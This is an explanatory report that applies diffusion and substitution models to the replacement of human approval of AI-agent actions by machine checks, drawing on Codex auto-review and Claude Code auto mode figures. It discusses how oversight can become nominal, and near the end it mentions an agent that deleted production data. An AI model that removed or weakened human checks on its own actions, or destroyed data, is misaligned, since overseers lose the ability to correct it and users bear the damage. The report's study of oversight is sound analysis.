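# How fast AI agents could replace human checks: what substitution and diffusion models predict

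## What human checks are and how adoption is measured

An AI agent is software that works towards a goal over many steps, taking actions such as running commands, editing files, sending messages and making payments. Most current agents are built on a large language model. A human check is a point at which a person can approve, change or stop what an agent does, before or after it acts. For example, a programmer might review code that an agent has written, or a bank employee might sign off a loan that an agent has assessed. Software can now make many of these decisions without a person. These machine checks often use a second AI model to review the work of the first.

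Replacing human checks with machine checks would be a case of a new method displacing an old one. Rural sociologists studied such changes in the 1920s and 1930s, when farmers were switching to new seed and equipment, and researchers in many fields have since built models of how they unfold. To apply those models to human checks, we first have to decide what counts as a check and which number to track over time.

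### Agents and the points where people can step in

Definitions of an agent differ in their details. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's digital regulator, IMDA, notes that there is no consensus definition. It instead lists common features: agents plan, decide and act with some independence, over several steps, towards a goal that a user has set. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, uses a stricter definition, in which an agent runs in a loop. It plans how to make progress, acts with the tools it has, observes the result, and repeats. This excludes software that answers one prompt and stops.

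Each pass through the loop can produce an action that a person could check. The program around the model, which Reid and colleagues call the harness, turns the model's output into these actions. A developer can set the harness to pause for human approval.

For example, OpenAI's personal assistants, called dots, can notice that a TV the user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less, look up the store's price-match policy and start a refund request once the user approves, according to OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*. The approval is a human check, but the dot watches the price and reads the policy without one. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) explains that users also define what a dot may do on its own, so whether a step has a human check can depend on a setting.

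### Four kinds of human check

The most familiar human check is approval before an action. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), major agent platforms independently arrived at the same design, in which the agent pauses before a consequential action, presents information to a person, and resumes only on an explicit, recorded decision. Amazon's version has two tiers, one where the user simply confirms the action and another where control returns to a person who can change the details before the agent continues. IMDA recommends approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions, such as permanently deleting data or making payments, and for unusual behaviour, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median.

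Under live supervision, by contrast, the agent continues unless someone watching it intervenes. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported on a February 2026 study by Anthropic, the maker of the coding agent Claude Code. New users let all of the agent's actions be approved automatically in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, at a rate of about 9% compared with 5% for new users. This suggests that some of them switched from approving actions to watching the agent, but that isn't certain, because a person may also interrupt just to add an instruction.

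The remaining two kinds come after the work is done. In the review of a sample, a person reads some of the finished work and judges the rest by it. Reid and colleagues suggest that organisations periodically draw a sample of completed workflows and ask reviewers to reconstruct what happened, on what evidence, and where someone could have intervened. They intend this to test the review process itself, by measuring things such as missed steps and how long reviewers take to understand what happened. An audit afterwards examines the record, on a schedule or because something went wrong, to establish what the agent did and whether it followed the rules.

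The timing of a check determines what it can achieve. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) distinguishes synchronous oversight, where a person monitors in real time and can intervene at once, from asynchronous oversight, where a person goes through logs or audits periodically. In the study, tutors read transcripts of students' conversations with an AI system and gave structured feedback on its answers. Their feedback could improve later answers, but it came after students had read any bad ones.

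Such a delay may be tolerable in tutoring, but it is less so for an email to a third party, a financial transaction or a change to a live database. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) argues that review after the fact is insufficient for such irreversible actions if it leaves an unacceptable risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. The EU data protection supervisor's *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) ranks real-time oversight as potentially the most consequential because an operator can still intervene before the system's output takes effect. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) classes an approval request as notification if the agent has already done something irreversible before asking, since the person no longer controls anything.

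People who work with agents every day combine these kinds of check and add some preparation. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also work. The developers watched agents in real time and reviewed the results, but they also set limits before giving the agent any task and worked out plans with it. Approving a plan is a form of approval before action, but one approval covers many steps. Setting limits is harder to classify because it determines which decisions reach a person rather than checking any particular decision. The sample is small and consists of heavy users at well-resourced firms, so the study is better evidence of which forms of oversight exist than of how common each one is.

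### Three ways a check can end

A human check can disappear, for example when someone turns off the approval prompts and the agent goes on making the same decisions with no review. A machine check can also replace it, with a second model or a set of rules approving or rejecting what a person used to. Or the check can become nominal, meaning that it still formally exists but seldom changes an outcome.

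All three endings can occur in one product. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 25% of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypasses permission prompts, and users approved 97% of the prompts they saw. In August 2026, the company made an automated classifier the default in place of those prompts on most of its subscription plans. The 97% approval rate doesn't by itself show that users were inattentive, because most commands are safe and an attentive reviewer would approve most of them too. IMDA treats a low rate of human overrides as a possible sign of rubber-stamping and suggests tracking response times alongside it.

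Human checks can also end for only some of the decisions in a task. In a submission to a US government consultation, which the Singapore Consensus cites, Microsoft argued that only higher-impact or uncertain actions should go to human reviewers. A firm that followed this advice would keep human approval for those actions and end it for the rest.

How a human check ends affects what appears in a firm's logs. The number of human approvals falls whether the firm drops its approval prompts or hands them to a classifier, although the agent's actions are still checked only if a classifier takes over. If the check becomes nominal, with people still approving actions but no longer really reviewing them, the logs don't change.

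A company's records can therefore show human approval for a decision that regulators consider automated. *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, from the Spanish data protection authority (AEPD), relies on EU guidelines under which a decision is still "solely automated" if a person routinely applies machine-generated profiles without any actual influence on the result. EDPS similarly considers a process automated in effect if an operator accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it.

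### Machine share and the choice of unit

Machine share is the fraction of decisions in a given task that pass with no human check. It includes decisions that a machine check has approved and decisions that nothing has reviewed. The measured share depends heavily on what counts as a decision.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a feature of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Codex works inside a sandbox, a closed-off area where it can read files and run commands without asking. Actions that reach outside the sandbox used to need a person's approval, but with the new feature a separate agent reviews them instead. In an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions from OpenAI's own use, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The reviewing agent approved 713 of the other 720 and rejected 7. Codex found a safer route on its own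 after 4 of the rejections, and stopped and asked the user after the other 3.

So the number of requests to a person fell from 720 to 3. The effect on machine share depends on the denominator:

| Decisions counted | Machine share with manual approval | Machine share with the reviewing agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All 10,000 actions | 92.8% | 99.97% |
| The 720 actions that left the sandbox | 0% | 99.6% |

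Counting only the actions that once needed approval is a better way to measure whether machines are replacing human checks than counting every action, because people never checked the sandboxed actions. By the narrower count, machine checks take over nearly the whole task in a single step. Counting every action would suggest that people were hardly involved to begin with and that little has changed. OpenAI cautions that the ratios depend on the use case and on how the sandbox is set up.

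Standing permissions raise a similar problem. IMDA describes CodeBuddy, a coding agent from the Chinese company Tencent, in which a user's approval to edit files lasts for one session, while approval to run a shell command is permanent for that project or command. One click may therefore cover hundreds of later runs. It seems most sensible to count the click as one human check and the later runs towards machine share, because nobody looks at those runs when they happen. A firm could defend counting the later runs as human-checked instead, which would make its machine share far lower.

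Many published figures count adopters rather than decisions. For example, Anthropic reported in 2026 that the share of projects with some coding-agent activity on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, had more than doubled since late 2025. That figure measures how widely people use agents, but not whether anyone read the code.

The number of adopters tends to rise faster than actual use. Hybrid seed corn took more than ten years to spread through Iowa, and most farmers at first planted it on only a fraction of their fields, so a count of farmers would have risen well before a count of acres. Two firms that adopt agents may also treat human checks quite differently. Reid and colleagues consulted a selection of industry representatives, from insurers and online marketplaces to start-ups that supply agents, and found two main types of deployment as of mid-2026: internal productivity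 agents, whose output a person can review or software can verify, and tightly restricted agents that deal with customers or process documents. A firm whose programmers read all agent-written code and a firm whose customer-service agent answers queries unattended would each count as one adopter.

A third possible measure is the number of reviewers employed. It bears most directly on jobs, but it is a slow and imprecise indicator of changes in human checking. An oversight role, meaning a job or part of a job that consists of making human checks, is often part of another occupation. Programmers, for example, both write and review code, and no employment survey records the hours they spend reviewing. A firm may also keep its reviewers after adopting machine checks, but give them other work or less time to review each item.

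Adoption in the same industry over the same years would follow different curves depending on whether it is measured by the number of firms using agents, decisions made without a human check, or reviewers employed. The number of firms using agents could be close to its limit while the number of decisions made without a human check is still rising and the number of reviewers has barely changed.

### Share and volume

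Because machine share is a proportion, it can rise while people make more checks than ever. This happens whenever the total number of agent decisions grows faster than the human share shrinks. The total is growing quickly in software. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) warn that the volume of code from autonomous systems soon exceeds the limits of thorough human oversight. Reid and colleagues also treat oversight as depending on whether a reviewer can keep up with the pace and volume of an agent's decisions.

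The number of human reviews can therefore rise even as the human share of checks collapses, so whether oversight seems to be expanding depends on the measure used. Demand for reviewers follows the number of human checks. Exposure to unreviewed mistakes depends on how many decisions no person checks, and that number can grow even if the machine share stays flat, because agents do more.

Machine share can also rise without agents replacing any human checks, because agents can take on work that people rarely did. Few people, for example, would keep watching the price of a TV they had already bought. An agent that does so adds decisions that no human checks, which raises machine share across all tasks combined. It is therefore safer to measure machine share within a single task, preferably one that had human checks before agents arrived.

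### The S-curve

Once the task and the unit are fixed, one can plot the machine share against time. A new method's share usually follows an S-curve, growing slowly at first, then fast, then slowly again as it nears its limit. Early on, few people have tried the method, so others have little experience to go on. As more people adopt it, the rest can see how well it works, and adoption speeds up. Towards the end, the people who haven't switched are mostly those for whom the change is costly, unattractive or forbidden.

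Three numbers determine the curve: its start (when adoption begins), its speed (how steeply the share then rises), and its ceiling (the share at which it stops). The ceiling can be below 100%. Many innovations level off at a partial share, and a law that reserves certain decisions for people would limit the machine share in the same way. The numbers can also differ greatly between tasks, so an early start in approving shell commands is, by itself, weak evidence of when machines will begin to sign off medical scans.

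Forecasts about human checks differ largely over these numbers. Those who think human checks will last for decades expect machine share to start rising late, rise slowly or level off at a low value. Others expect machine checks to replace most human ones soon, and think they should, because machines will do the job better. A more worried group also expects a fast rise, but thinks competition would cause it by pushing firms to remove human checks while people are still needed. Some expect reviewers to stay in place but stop checking. Machine share would then hardly change if calculated from approval logs, but would keep rising if nominal checks were counted as machine decisions.

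## How substitution and diffusion models work

Substitution models track the share of a task or market that a new method takes from an old one. Diffusion models track the spread of a new product or practice through a population of possible adopters. Both share much of their mathematics and usually produce an S-curve, but the cause of the curve differs between models. Organisations switch because others have done so in some models, and once the change pays for itself in others. A publicised failure of a machine check might stop organisations from copying others that have replaced human checks, but it would have less effect on a firm that had worked out its own costs and benefits.

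### Start, speed and ceiling in hybrid corn

The practice of describing an S-curve by its start, speed and ceiling owes much to a study of seed. Griliches (1957), in *Hybrid Corn*, used yearly figures for the percentage of corn acreage that farmers planted with hybrid seed in 31 US states and 132 smaller districts. He assumed that each area was moving from one stable level of use to another, and he fitted a logistic curve to the path between them. With the midpoint written out, the equation is:

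P = K / (1 + e^(−b(t − t0)))

P is the share at time t, K is the ceiling, b is the speed, and t0 is the date when the share reaches half of the ceiling. The share grows at a rate of bP(K − P)/K, which gives the curve its S-shape. The curve never reaches zero, so it has no natural starting point, and Griliches took the start to be the date when an area reached 10% of its ceiling.

The areas differed greatly on all three numbers:

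| State | Start | Speed (b) | Ceiling | Years from 10% to 90% of ceiling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Iowa | 1936 | 1.02 | 100% | 4.3 |
| Tennessee | 1943 | 0.34 | 80% | 12.9 |
| Georgia | 1948 | 0.50 | 80% | 8.8 |

Georgia started using hybrid seed five years after Tennessee but then adopted it faster, so a late start doesn't imply a slow change. Change can also be quick after a long wait. A company first sold hybrid seed in Iowa in 1924, and the seed's share was still only 6% in 1935, but by 1940 it was 90%.

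The curves explained between 89% and 99% of the variation in each state. Griliches warned readers to take these figures "with a grain of salt". He had calculated them on transformed data, after discarding readings below 5% and above 95% of the ceiling. He also set each ceiling by eye, trying different values until the points fell on a straight line. This method works when the data already run close to the ceiling, but would help little with a task in which the machine share is still 10%.

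Griliches attributed when adoption started to supply. Hybrid corn was a method of breeding, and each region needed hybrids suited to its own climate. Seed companies went first to the regions where they could sell the most, so southern farmers had no satisfactory hybrids to adopt before the mid-1940s. Similarly, someone has to build a machine check that works for a particular task before anyone can use it. If the machine share of scan reading in hospitals is low, this may be because no adequate machine check exists rather than because doctors are reluctant to use one.

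How fast and how far hybrid corn spread depended on how much farmers stood to gain. Griliches (1960), in *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation*, noted that hybrids yielded about 15 to 20% more than older varieties almost everywhere. That meant more extra bushels on good land than on poor land, and more extra income on farms with many acres of corn, so farmers in those places switched faster. In the dry western parts of Nebraska, South Dakota and Kansas, hybrid seed was profitable only on the better or irrigated land, and its share levelled off at about 30 to 60%. By analogy, machine checks should spread fastest where organisations make many expensive human checks of the same kind, and should level off at a lower share where much of the work is rare or awkward to automate.

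### What makes some innovations spread faster

In 1961, the American economist Edwin Mansfield proposed a more explicit theory of how fast innovations spread, using 12 innovations in brewing, coal mining, steel and railroads. In his model, a firm becomes more likely to adopt an innovation as more of its competitors do. It is also more likely to adopt innovations that are more profitable or require a smaller investment.

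Mansfield worked in two steps, which Metcalfe, in *Ed Mansfield and the Diffusion of Innovation*, describes. He first showed that these assumptions lead to a logistic curve if one drops the more complicated terms from the equation. He then estimated the speed of each innovation and related it to profit and cost:

b = c0 + c1 × profitability − c2 × investment

The constant c0 differs between industries, while c1 and c2 are the same for all. Profitability and investment typically accounted for about nine tenths of the variation in speed. Mansfield (1965), in *Innovation and Technical Change in the Railroad Industry*, reported a correlation of 0.997 for a version based on the time between adoption by 10% and by 90% of major firms. This correlation is less impressive than it looks because the equation uses six fitted numbers (four industry constants and two coefficients) to describe 12 innovations.

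Mansfield measured profitability by dividing the payback period that firms normally required by the payback period of the innovation. If a firm wants investments to pay for themselves within two years, and a machine check does so in three months, its relative profitability is 8. Most of the gain would come from lower verification cost, which is the cost, mainly in skilled human time, of finding out whether an agent's work is right. Mansfield's chart for the railroads covers values from 1.3 to 2.0. His results therefore suggest that cheap and profitable machine checks would spread quickly, but we can't use them to estimate how quickly, because a value of 8 is far outside the range he plotted.

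The industry constants also affect how fast an innovation spreads. In one comparison, with profitability and investment held equal, an innovation took about 14 years less to spread in brewing than in the railroads. Mansfield thought conservative managers, weak finances and the attitude of railway workers might partly explain why the railroads were slower. A machine check that software firms adopt within a year might take much longer to spread among banks, even if it saved both the same amount.

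Mansfield also separated the spread of a technology from firm to firm from its spread within each firm. It took about 15 years for all the major railroads to begin using diesel locomotives. Each railroad then had to replace the rest of its steam engines. In a random sample of 30 railroads, diesels took an average of nine years to go from 10% to 90% of the locomotive stock, although six railroads needed only three or four years and three needed 14 or more.

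The stage within firms could be far shorter for human checks than for diesel locomotives, because a firm can extend a machine check to a whole task by changing a setting, while a railroad had to buy every diesel. OpenAI's reviewing agent, for example, took over nearly all of Codex's approval requests at once. Adoption is then likely to spread more slowly between firms, or between tasks within a firm.

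### Log-odds and takeover time

Fisher and Pry (1971), in *A simple substitution model of technological change*, needed fewer numbers. They assumed that once a new method has taken a few per cent of a market, it will go on to replace the old one completely. This fixes the ceiling at 100% and leaves only the speed and the timing:

ln(f/(1 − f)) = 2a(t − t0)

Here f is the new method's share, 1 − f is the old method's share, and t0 is the date when each has half. The left-hand side is the log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the new share to the old share. The slope, 2a, is the same quantity as the speed b in the corn equation. If substitution follows this model, the log-odds rises in a straight line, and departures from a line are much easier to see than departures from an S-curve.

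The takeover time is how long the new technology's share takes to rise from 10% to 90%. The ratio of new to old is 1/9 at 10% and 9 at 90%, so it has to grow 81-fold. Its natural logarithm rises by 2a every year, so the takeover time is ln 81/(2a) years, or about 4.39/(2a).

Suppose that the machine share in some task rises from 5% to 20% in a year:

- At 5%, the log-odds is ln(0.05/0.95) = −2.94.
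- At 20%, it is ln(0.20/0.80) = −1.39.
- The slope is the difference, about 1.56 a year.
- The takeover time is 4.39/1.56, or about 2.8 years.
- The log-odds is zero at the midpoint, so machines reach half of all decisions 1.39/1.56 = 0.9 years after the second reading.

On this path, the machine share would be 54% one year after the second reading and 85% after two years. Someone who expected it to keep rising by 15 percentage points a year would predict 35% and 50%. Both forecasts fit the same two readings, so a fast change can look slow in the early figures.

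Fisher and Pry found that their equation closely fitted a wide variety of past substitutions. Marchetti, Nakicenovic and colleagues later applied the approach to about 300 cases in energy, some with 150 years of data, and described the fits as consistently good in *The Dynamics of Energy Systems and the Logistic Substitution Model* (1978). The speeds varied widely. Worldwide, a new energy source took about 100 years to go from 1% to 50% of the market, which implies a takeover time of more than 90 years. The same equation can therefore describe a change that takes three years or a century, so estimating the speed of a particular substitution requires data about that substitution.

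A good fit to past data is weaker evidence for the theory than a successful forecast. Griliches cited a mathematical reason from the biologist Alfred Lotka. If the speed of a change depends in some unknown way on how far the change has gone, approximating that relationship with a quadratic, the simplest curved form, produces a logistic curve. Many different processes will therefore look roughly logistic. Griliches treated the curve as a summary of the data, somewhat like an average, and looked elsewhere for the causes.

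### Outside influence and imitation

In a purely logistic model, adoption can't begin until someone has already adopted, because growth is proportional to the existing share. Frank Bass, a marketing researcher, dealt with this in a 1969 model of first purchases of consumer durables. He divided the reasons for buying into two:

dF/dt = (p + qF)(1 − F)

F is the fraction of eventual adopters who have adopted so far, and 1 − F is the fraction who haven't. The coefficient of innovation, p, is the rate at which people adopt regardless of what others do, for example because of advertising. The coefficient of imitation, q, measures how much people's likelihood of adopting rises as others adopt. If p is zero, the equation becomes logistic. If q is zero, adoption is fastest at the start and then slows, so there is no S-curve.

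The rate of adoption peaks when the right-hand side is largest. Multiplied out, it is p + (q − p)F − qF², which reaches its maximum at F = (q − p)/(2q). To find when this happens, one can solve the equation with F = 0 at the start:

ln[(p + qF) / (p(1 − F))] = (p + q)t

At the peak, p + qF equals (p + q)/2 and 1 − F equals (p + q)/(2q). Their ratio is q, so the left-hand side reduces to ln(q/p), and the time of the peak is:

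t = ln(q/p) / (p + q)

Published estimates average about 0.03 a year for p and 0.38 for q. With these values, adoption peaks after 6.2 years, when 46% of eventual adopters have adopted and about 11% are adopting each year. The share passes 10% after 2.3 years and 90% after 11.8 years, a takeover time of 9.5 years. Weaker outside influence mostly delays adoption. If p is only 0.01, at the low end of the usual range, the peak comes after 9.3 years.

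For human checks, p would cover influences such as a supplier's sales efforts or price cuts, and q would cover what firms learn from competitors that have already removed a human check. A change of default doesn't fit a constant p well. Anthropic's change to Claude Code, for example, moved many users to a machine check at once, whether or not they had been considering one. The resulting jump on a graph could easily be mistaken for a high rate of imitation.

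The imitation coefficient q is negative if early adopters have accidents that put others off. Adoption then stops when p + qF reaches zero. With p at 0.03 and q at −0.06, it would stop at 50%.

The typical values for the Bass model come mostly from products that people decide to buy once. An organisation can turn a machine check on and later turn it off again, but the basic model cannot represent this. The typical values are therefore a poor guide to how fast human checks would disappear, although the model's distinction between outside influence and imitation is still useful.

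### Thresholds

In threshold models, each organisation switches when its own benefits exceed its costs, so adoption can spread without imitation. Alpay and Alpay (2025) state such a rule for AI agents in *Reliability, Embeddedness, and Agency*. The benefit of using an agent for a task is the value of success multiplied by its probability, minus the expected cost of failure, the time spent (including time for oversight) and the friction of switching between applications. Users eventually adopt the agent for a task only if it leaves them better off. The ceiling on adoption is therefore the share of tasks, weighted by volume, for which the agent does so. Part of the paper's data is synthetic, so the paper is more useful as a precise statement of the rule than as evidence that organisations follow it.

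We can write a simpler rule for human checks. Suppose a machine check costs almost nothing but lets through more mistakes than a person would. An organisation should switch if

s > e × L

where s is the cost of one human check, e is the number of extra mistakes per decision, and L is the loss that the organisation bears from each mistake. Rearranged, this says that the extra risk must be lower than s/L. That is the organisation's risk threshold, the estimated risk below which it lets a decision pass with no person involved. A firm that spends $20 on each human check and loses $100,000 from each mistake would switch once the machine check caused fewer than one extra mistake in 5,000 decisions.

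In an invented example, a large group of firms all spend $20 per check but would lose different amounts from a mistake. The median loss is $100,000, about two thirds of firms would lose between $32,000 and $320,000, and the logarithms of the losses follow a bell curve. Each year, the rate of extra mistakes from machine checks falls to a little under a third of its previous level.

| Year | Extra mistakes from machine checks | Firms switch if a mistake costs them less than | Firms that have switched |
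| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 in 500 | $10,000 | 2% |
| 1 | 1 in 1,600 | $32,000 | 16% |
| 2 | 1 in 5,000 | $100,000 | 50% |
| 3 | 1 in 16,000 | $320,000 | 84% |
| 4 | 1 in 50,000 | $1 million | 98% |

The S-curve in the last column comes from adding together firms that each go from checking everything to checking nothing in a single step. It is steep in the middle because many firms have similar amounts at stake. A manager at one firm could see no change for three years and then lose every human check in a week, so a firm's own history may give little warning.

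In this example, low-stakes decisions lose their human checks first because machines are assumed to make more mistakes than people. Alpay and Alpay compare an agent with a chat assistant. When the agent is more reliable but takes more time or involves more friction, its advantage is greatest on tasks where failures are most serious. If machine checks became more accurate than human ones but remained expensive to run, high-stakes decisions might lose their human checks first.

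Imitation and thresholds can both produce an S-curve, and Metcalfe makes the general point that one can't infer the process from the shape of a diffusion curve. To tell imitation from thresholds, a researcher would need to know why firms switched, or to compare firms with the same stakes but different exposure to earlier adopters.

### When human, mixed and machine checks compete

The models so far have one new method competing with one old one. Many organisations use a mixed check, in which a machine approves routine actions and refers the rest to a person. A model that includes mixed checks needs a third competing method. It also has to count projects or firms instead of decisions, because any single decision either reaches a person or doesn't.

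Marchetti and colleagues had the same problem with energy, where wood, coal, oil and gas all competed at once. The shares have to add up to 100%, which they can't do if three or more sources each follow their own logistic curve. So they let every source but one follow a logistic curve, rising or falling, and gave the remaining source whatever share was left. That source is the oldest of those still growing. It rises while it takes share from older sources, then peaks and declines as newer ones take share from it. In the world data, no source ever took the whole market, and shares peaked at about 60 to 70%.

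Applied to human checks, the model treats mixed checks as the middle source. Suppose 80% of projects start with only human checks, 18% with mixed checks and 2% with only machine checks. Suppose also that the log-odds of human-only checking fall by 1 each year, while those of machine-only checking rise by 1.

| Year | Human only | Mixed | Machine only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 80% | 18% | 2% |
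| 1 | 60% | 35% | 5% |
| 2 | 35% | 52% | 13% |
| 3 | 17% | 54% | 29% |
| 4 | 7% | 40% | 53% |
| 5 | 3% | 22% | 75% |

In years 2 and 3, mixed checking has just over half of all projects and its share is barely changing. Two years later, its share has more than halved. This decline happens because the example assumes that machine-only checking keeps growing, so it can't show that mixed checks really are temporary. It does show that a few years of stability wouldn't prove that organisations had settled on a permanent division of labour between people and machines. The growth of machine-only checking would be the better figure to watch.

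One might ask why every organisation doesn't move straight to the best option. Spinrad (1980), in *Market Substitution Models and Economic Parameters*, suggests that decision-makers differ in how they treat risk. The boldest choose whatever looks most profitable, while the most cautious choose whatever is most common. Spinrad therefore makes the growth of a technology depend on its economic merit multiplied by people's confidence in it, and measures confidence by how widely they already use it. In simplified form, the share f of any method changes at the rate

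df/dt = g × f × (average cost − the method's own cost)

where g sets how strongly the market responds to cost. A method gains share if it is cheaper than the average of all the methods in use, and loses share if it is more expensive. With only two methods, the equation reduces to Fisher and Pry's, and the slope 2a equals g multiplied by the cost gap between old and new. The cost gap is therefore what the log-odds slope represents, at least in this version of the theory.

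### Where the assumptions fit human checks badly

A straight log-odds line requires this cost gap to stay constant. Robinson (1979) argues in *Technological Shift* that the gap usually changes because producers learn. Costs fall as total output grows, and they fall fastest for a new technology, whose producers have the most left to learn. A new technology that starts out far more expensive than the old one may never become established unless there is a niche where customers will pay more. Plastics, for example, replaced whalebone and tortoiseshell before they competed with glass and metal.

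AI models are improving quickly, so the advantage of machine checks will probably grow during adoption. In the example that went from 5% to 20%, the machine share would reach 90% about 28 months after the second reading if the slope stayed at 1.56. If the slope doubled after the second reading, it would take about 14 months. But the advantage could also shrink. Organisations will probably automate the easiest decisions first, leaving people with those that machines handle worst. The old method may also improve, which historians of technology call the sailing ship effect. For example, better tools for reviewers could make human checks cheaper.

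The assumption of a fixed ceiling is also doubtful. A constant ceiling fitted the hybrid corn data well except in marginal areas, but Griliches expected better hybrids to raise it. For human checks, a more capable model could raise the ceiling, and a new law or a serious accident could lower it. Metcalfe notes that if the ceiling rises along an S-curve, the result can look like one logistic curve built on top of another. The machine share of checks might therefore level off for some years, then climb again when organisations trust a new generation of models with riskier decisions.

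The choice of ceiling also changes what early figures mean. If the ceiling is 25%, a rise from 5% to 20% means that the change is nearly over, and the share a year later would be just under 25%, compared with 54% if the ceiling is 100%. Both ceilings fit the two early figures equally well, so choosing between them requires knowledge of the task, such as which decisions the law reserves for people.

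The most consequential assumption is that adopters bear all the losses from their choice. A farmer who planted a bad hybrid had a poor harvest and could go back to the old seed. A firm that removes a human check keeps the savings, but its customers or the public may suffer much of the harm from any extra mistakes. In the threshold rule, L is only the firm's own loss. Suppose a check costs $20 and a mistake does $200,000 of damage, of which the firm pays a quarter. The firm will switch when the extra risk of a mistake falls below 1 in 2,500. To account for all the damage, it should wait until the extra risk is below 1 in 10,000.

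A firm may also make the opposite error and keep human checks after they have stopped being worthwhile, if courts or customers punish it more harshly for a machine's mistake than for a person's.

The adoption curve shows none of this. If every firm in the threshold example bore only a quarter of the damage shown there, the S-curve would keep the same shape and arrive about 1.2 years earlier. Robinson makes a related point about technology in general, that improving each part of a system doesn't guarantee an improvement in the whole. Even a model that correctly predicted when firms would drop their human checks would not show whether they had dropped them too soon.

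## The view that human checks will last for decades

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known case for slow change in *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which took decades to change whole economies. They present their predictions as the median outcome and attach no probabilities. The essay covers AI's effects on society in general, but two of its predictions bear directly on human checks: that people will keep control of consequential decisions, and that controlling AI will take up a growing share of their work.

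### Invention, application and adoption

Narayanan and Kapoor separate three things that people often call AI progress. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns those methods into products that firms can use. Adoption is the decision to use a product, and widespread adoption may require firms, professional norms and laws to change. Each has its own speed limit, so a model can improve within months while organisations take years to adjust to it.

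The main precedent for this view is electricity. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, electric motors had little visible effect on productivity. Factories gained much from them only after owners redesigned the buildings around production lines and changed how they hired, trained and organised workers. Similarly, a bank might install a machine check for loans in a week and then spend years working out who is responsible for a bad loan.

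They also distrust adoption figures that ignore how much people use a technology. One survey found that 40% of US adults were using generative AI in August 2024, but their use came to between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours.

### Why consequential uses come last

On this view, delays are longest where mistakes can do serious harm. In earlier research, Narayanan and Kapoor listed about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as by predicting crime, insurance risk or child maltreatment. Most used decades-old statistical methods, usually regression with a few hand-picked variables. Complex methods were rare, and none used the transformer, the design behind today's language models.

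The 2025 essay gives safety as a major reason, because complex models can fail in ways that testing doesn't reveal. The health software company Epic sold a tool for predicting sepsis that looked accurate in internal tests. In hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and gave doctors an overwhelming number of false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it was partly detecting sepsis that a doctor had already spotted. Learning is also slower where errors do real damage. The program AlphaZero learned board games in hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars needed more than two decades, because developers had to expand driving on real roads cautiously, one round at a time.

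The list of 50 uses is good evidence that new methods reach consequential decisions late, but weaker evidence that people keep checking those decisions. This is because organisations did adopt the simple statistical tools widely, and a firm can replace a human check with a regression as easily as with a language model.

### Controlling AI as a job

Narayanan and Kapoor expect more use of audits and monitoring, rather than human approval of everything an agent does. They think requiring approval for everything loses most of the benefit of automation, so either the person starts approving actions without checking them or a less safe competitor wins. Audits would take place before deployment and periodically afterwards, while monitoring would have a person step in when a system departs from its expected behaviour. Technical limits would support both, for example circuit breakers that halt a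 system automatically, permissions that cover only what a task needs, and designs that make actions reversible.

This view predicts that approval before an action will become rarer, while live supervision and audits become more common. The removal of approval prompts in coding agents is consistent with this prediction, at least for routine commands.

The essay predicts that as machines become able to do more tasks, a growing share of human jobs and tasks will involve controlling AI. Factory work changed in a similar way: most work before the Industrial Revolution was manual, whereas factory workers now monitor assembly lines, program robots, manage quality checkpoints and deal with breakdowns. People would also spend more time specifying what they want, which takes a surprising amount of effort, as it does when outsourcing software development.

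Narayanan (2026) developed the idea in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote to a machine learning conference in July 2026. He argues that knowledge workers are becoming like crane operators, who stay in control while the machine does the heavy lifting. He expects effort to move from building systems to evaluating them. He thinks evaluation is hard to automate, partly because a general-purpose model needs testing in law, journalism and every other setting each time its abilities improve. He also opposes automating peer review because he thinks it would give AI systems control over the direction of research.

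That last point is a recommendation, one of many in this view. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) write in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that "AI as normal technology is as much a prescription as a prediction." Part of the forecast therefore depends on people deciding to keep control.

Oversight roles could grow even if machines took over most of the checking. Suppose people check half of the 1,000 decisions that a firm's agents make each week, and machines check the rest. A few years later, the agents make 20,000 decisions a week and people check 5% of them. The machines' share of checks has risen from 50% to 95%, but people now make 1,000 checks a week instead of 500. The prediction about jobs therefore depends on agents' work growing fast enough and on each check taking about as long as before.

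### Why firms would keep people in control

Narayanan and Kapoor expect market forces to be the main reason firms keep human checks, because poorly controlled AI will make too many mistakes to be worth using. Giving an AI system a whole task from start to finish makes the system harder to follow and correct, and they think the resulting risks will discourage firms from going too far, though the temptation will always be there. Narayanan said in 2026 that many companies that had rushed to automate business processes with agents were discovering the limits, the costs and sometimes the legal liability, for example after an agent deleted production data.

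Narayanan and Kapoor's main example of what happens to careless firms is self-driving cars. Waymo, which reportedly has a strong safety culture, leads the industry on safety. Cruise expanded more aggressively, lost its licence, fell behind Waymo and was due to shut down in 2025. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which had a notoriously lax safety culture. They believe that poor safety helped cause these failures. But a regulator took away Cruise's licence, so the example is weaker evidence about markets where no authority can shut a firm down.

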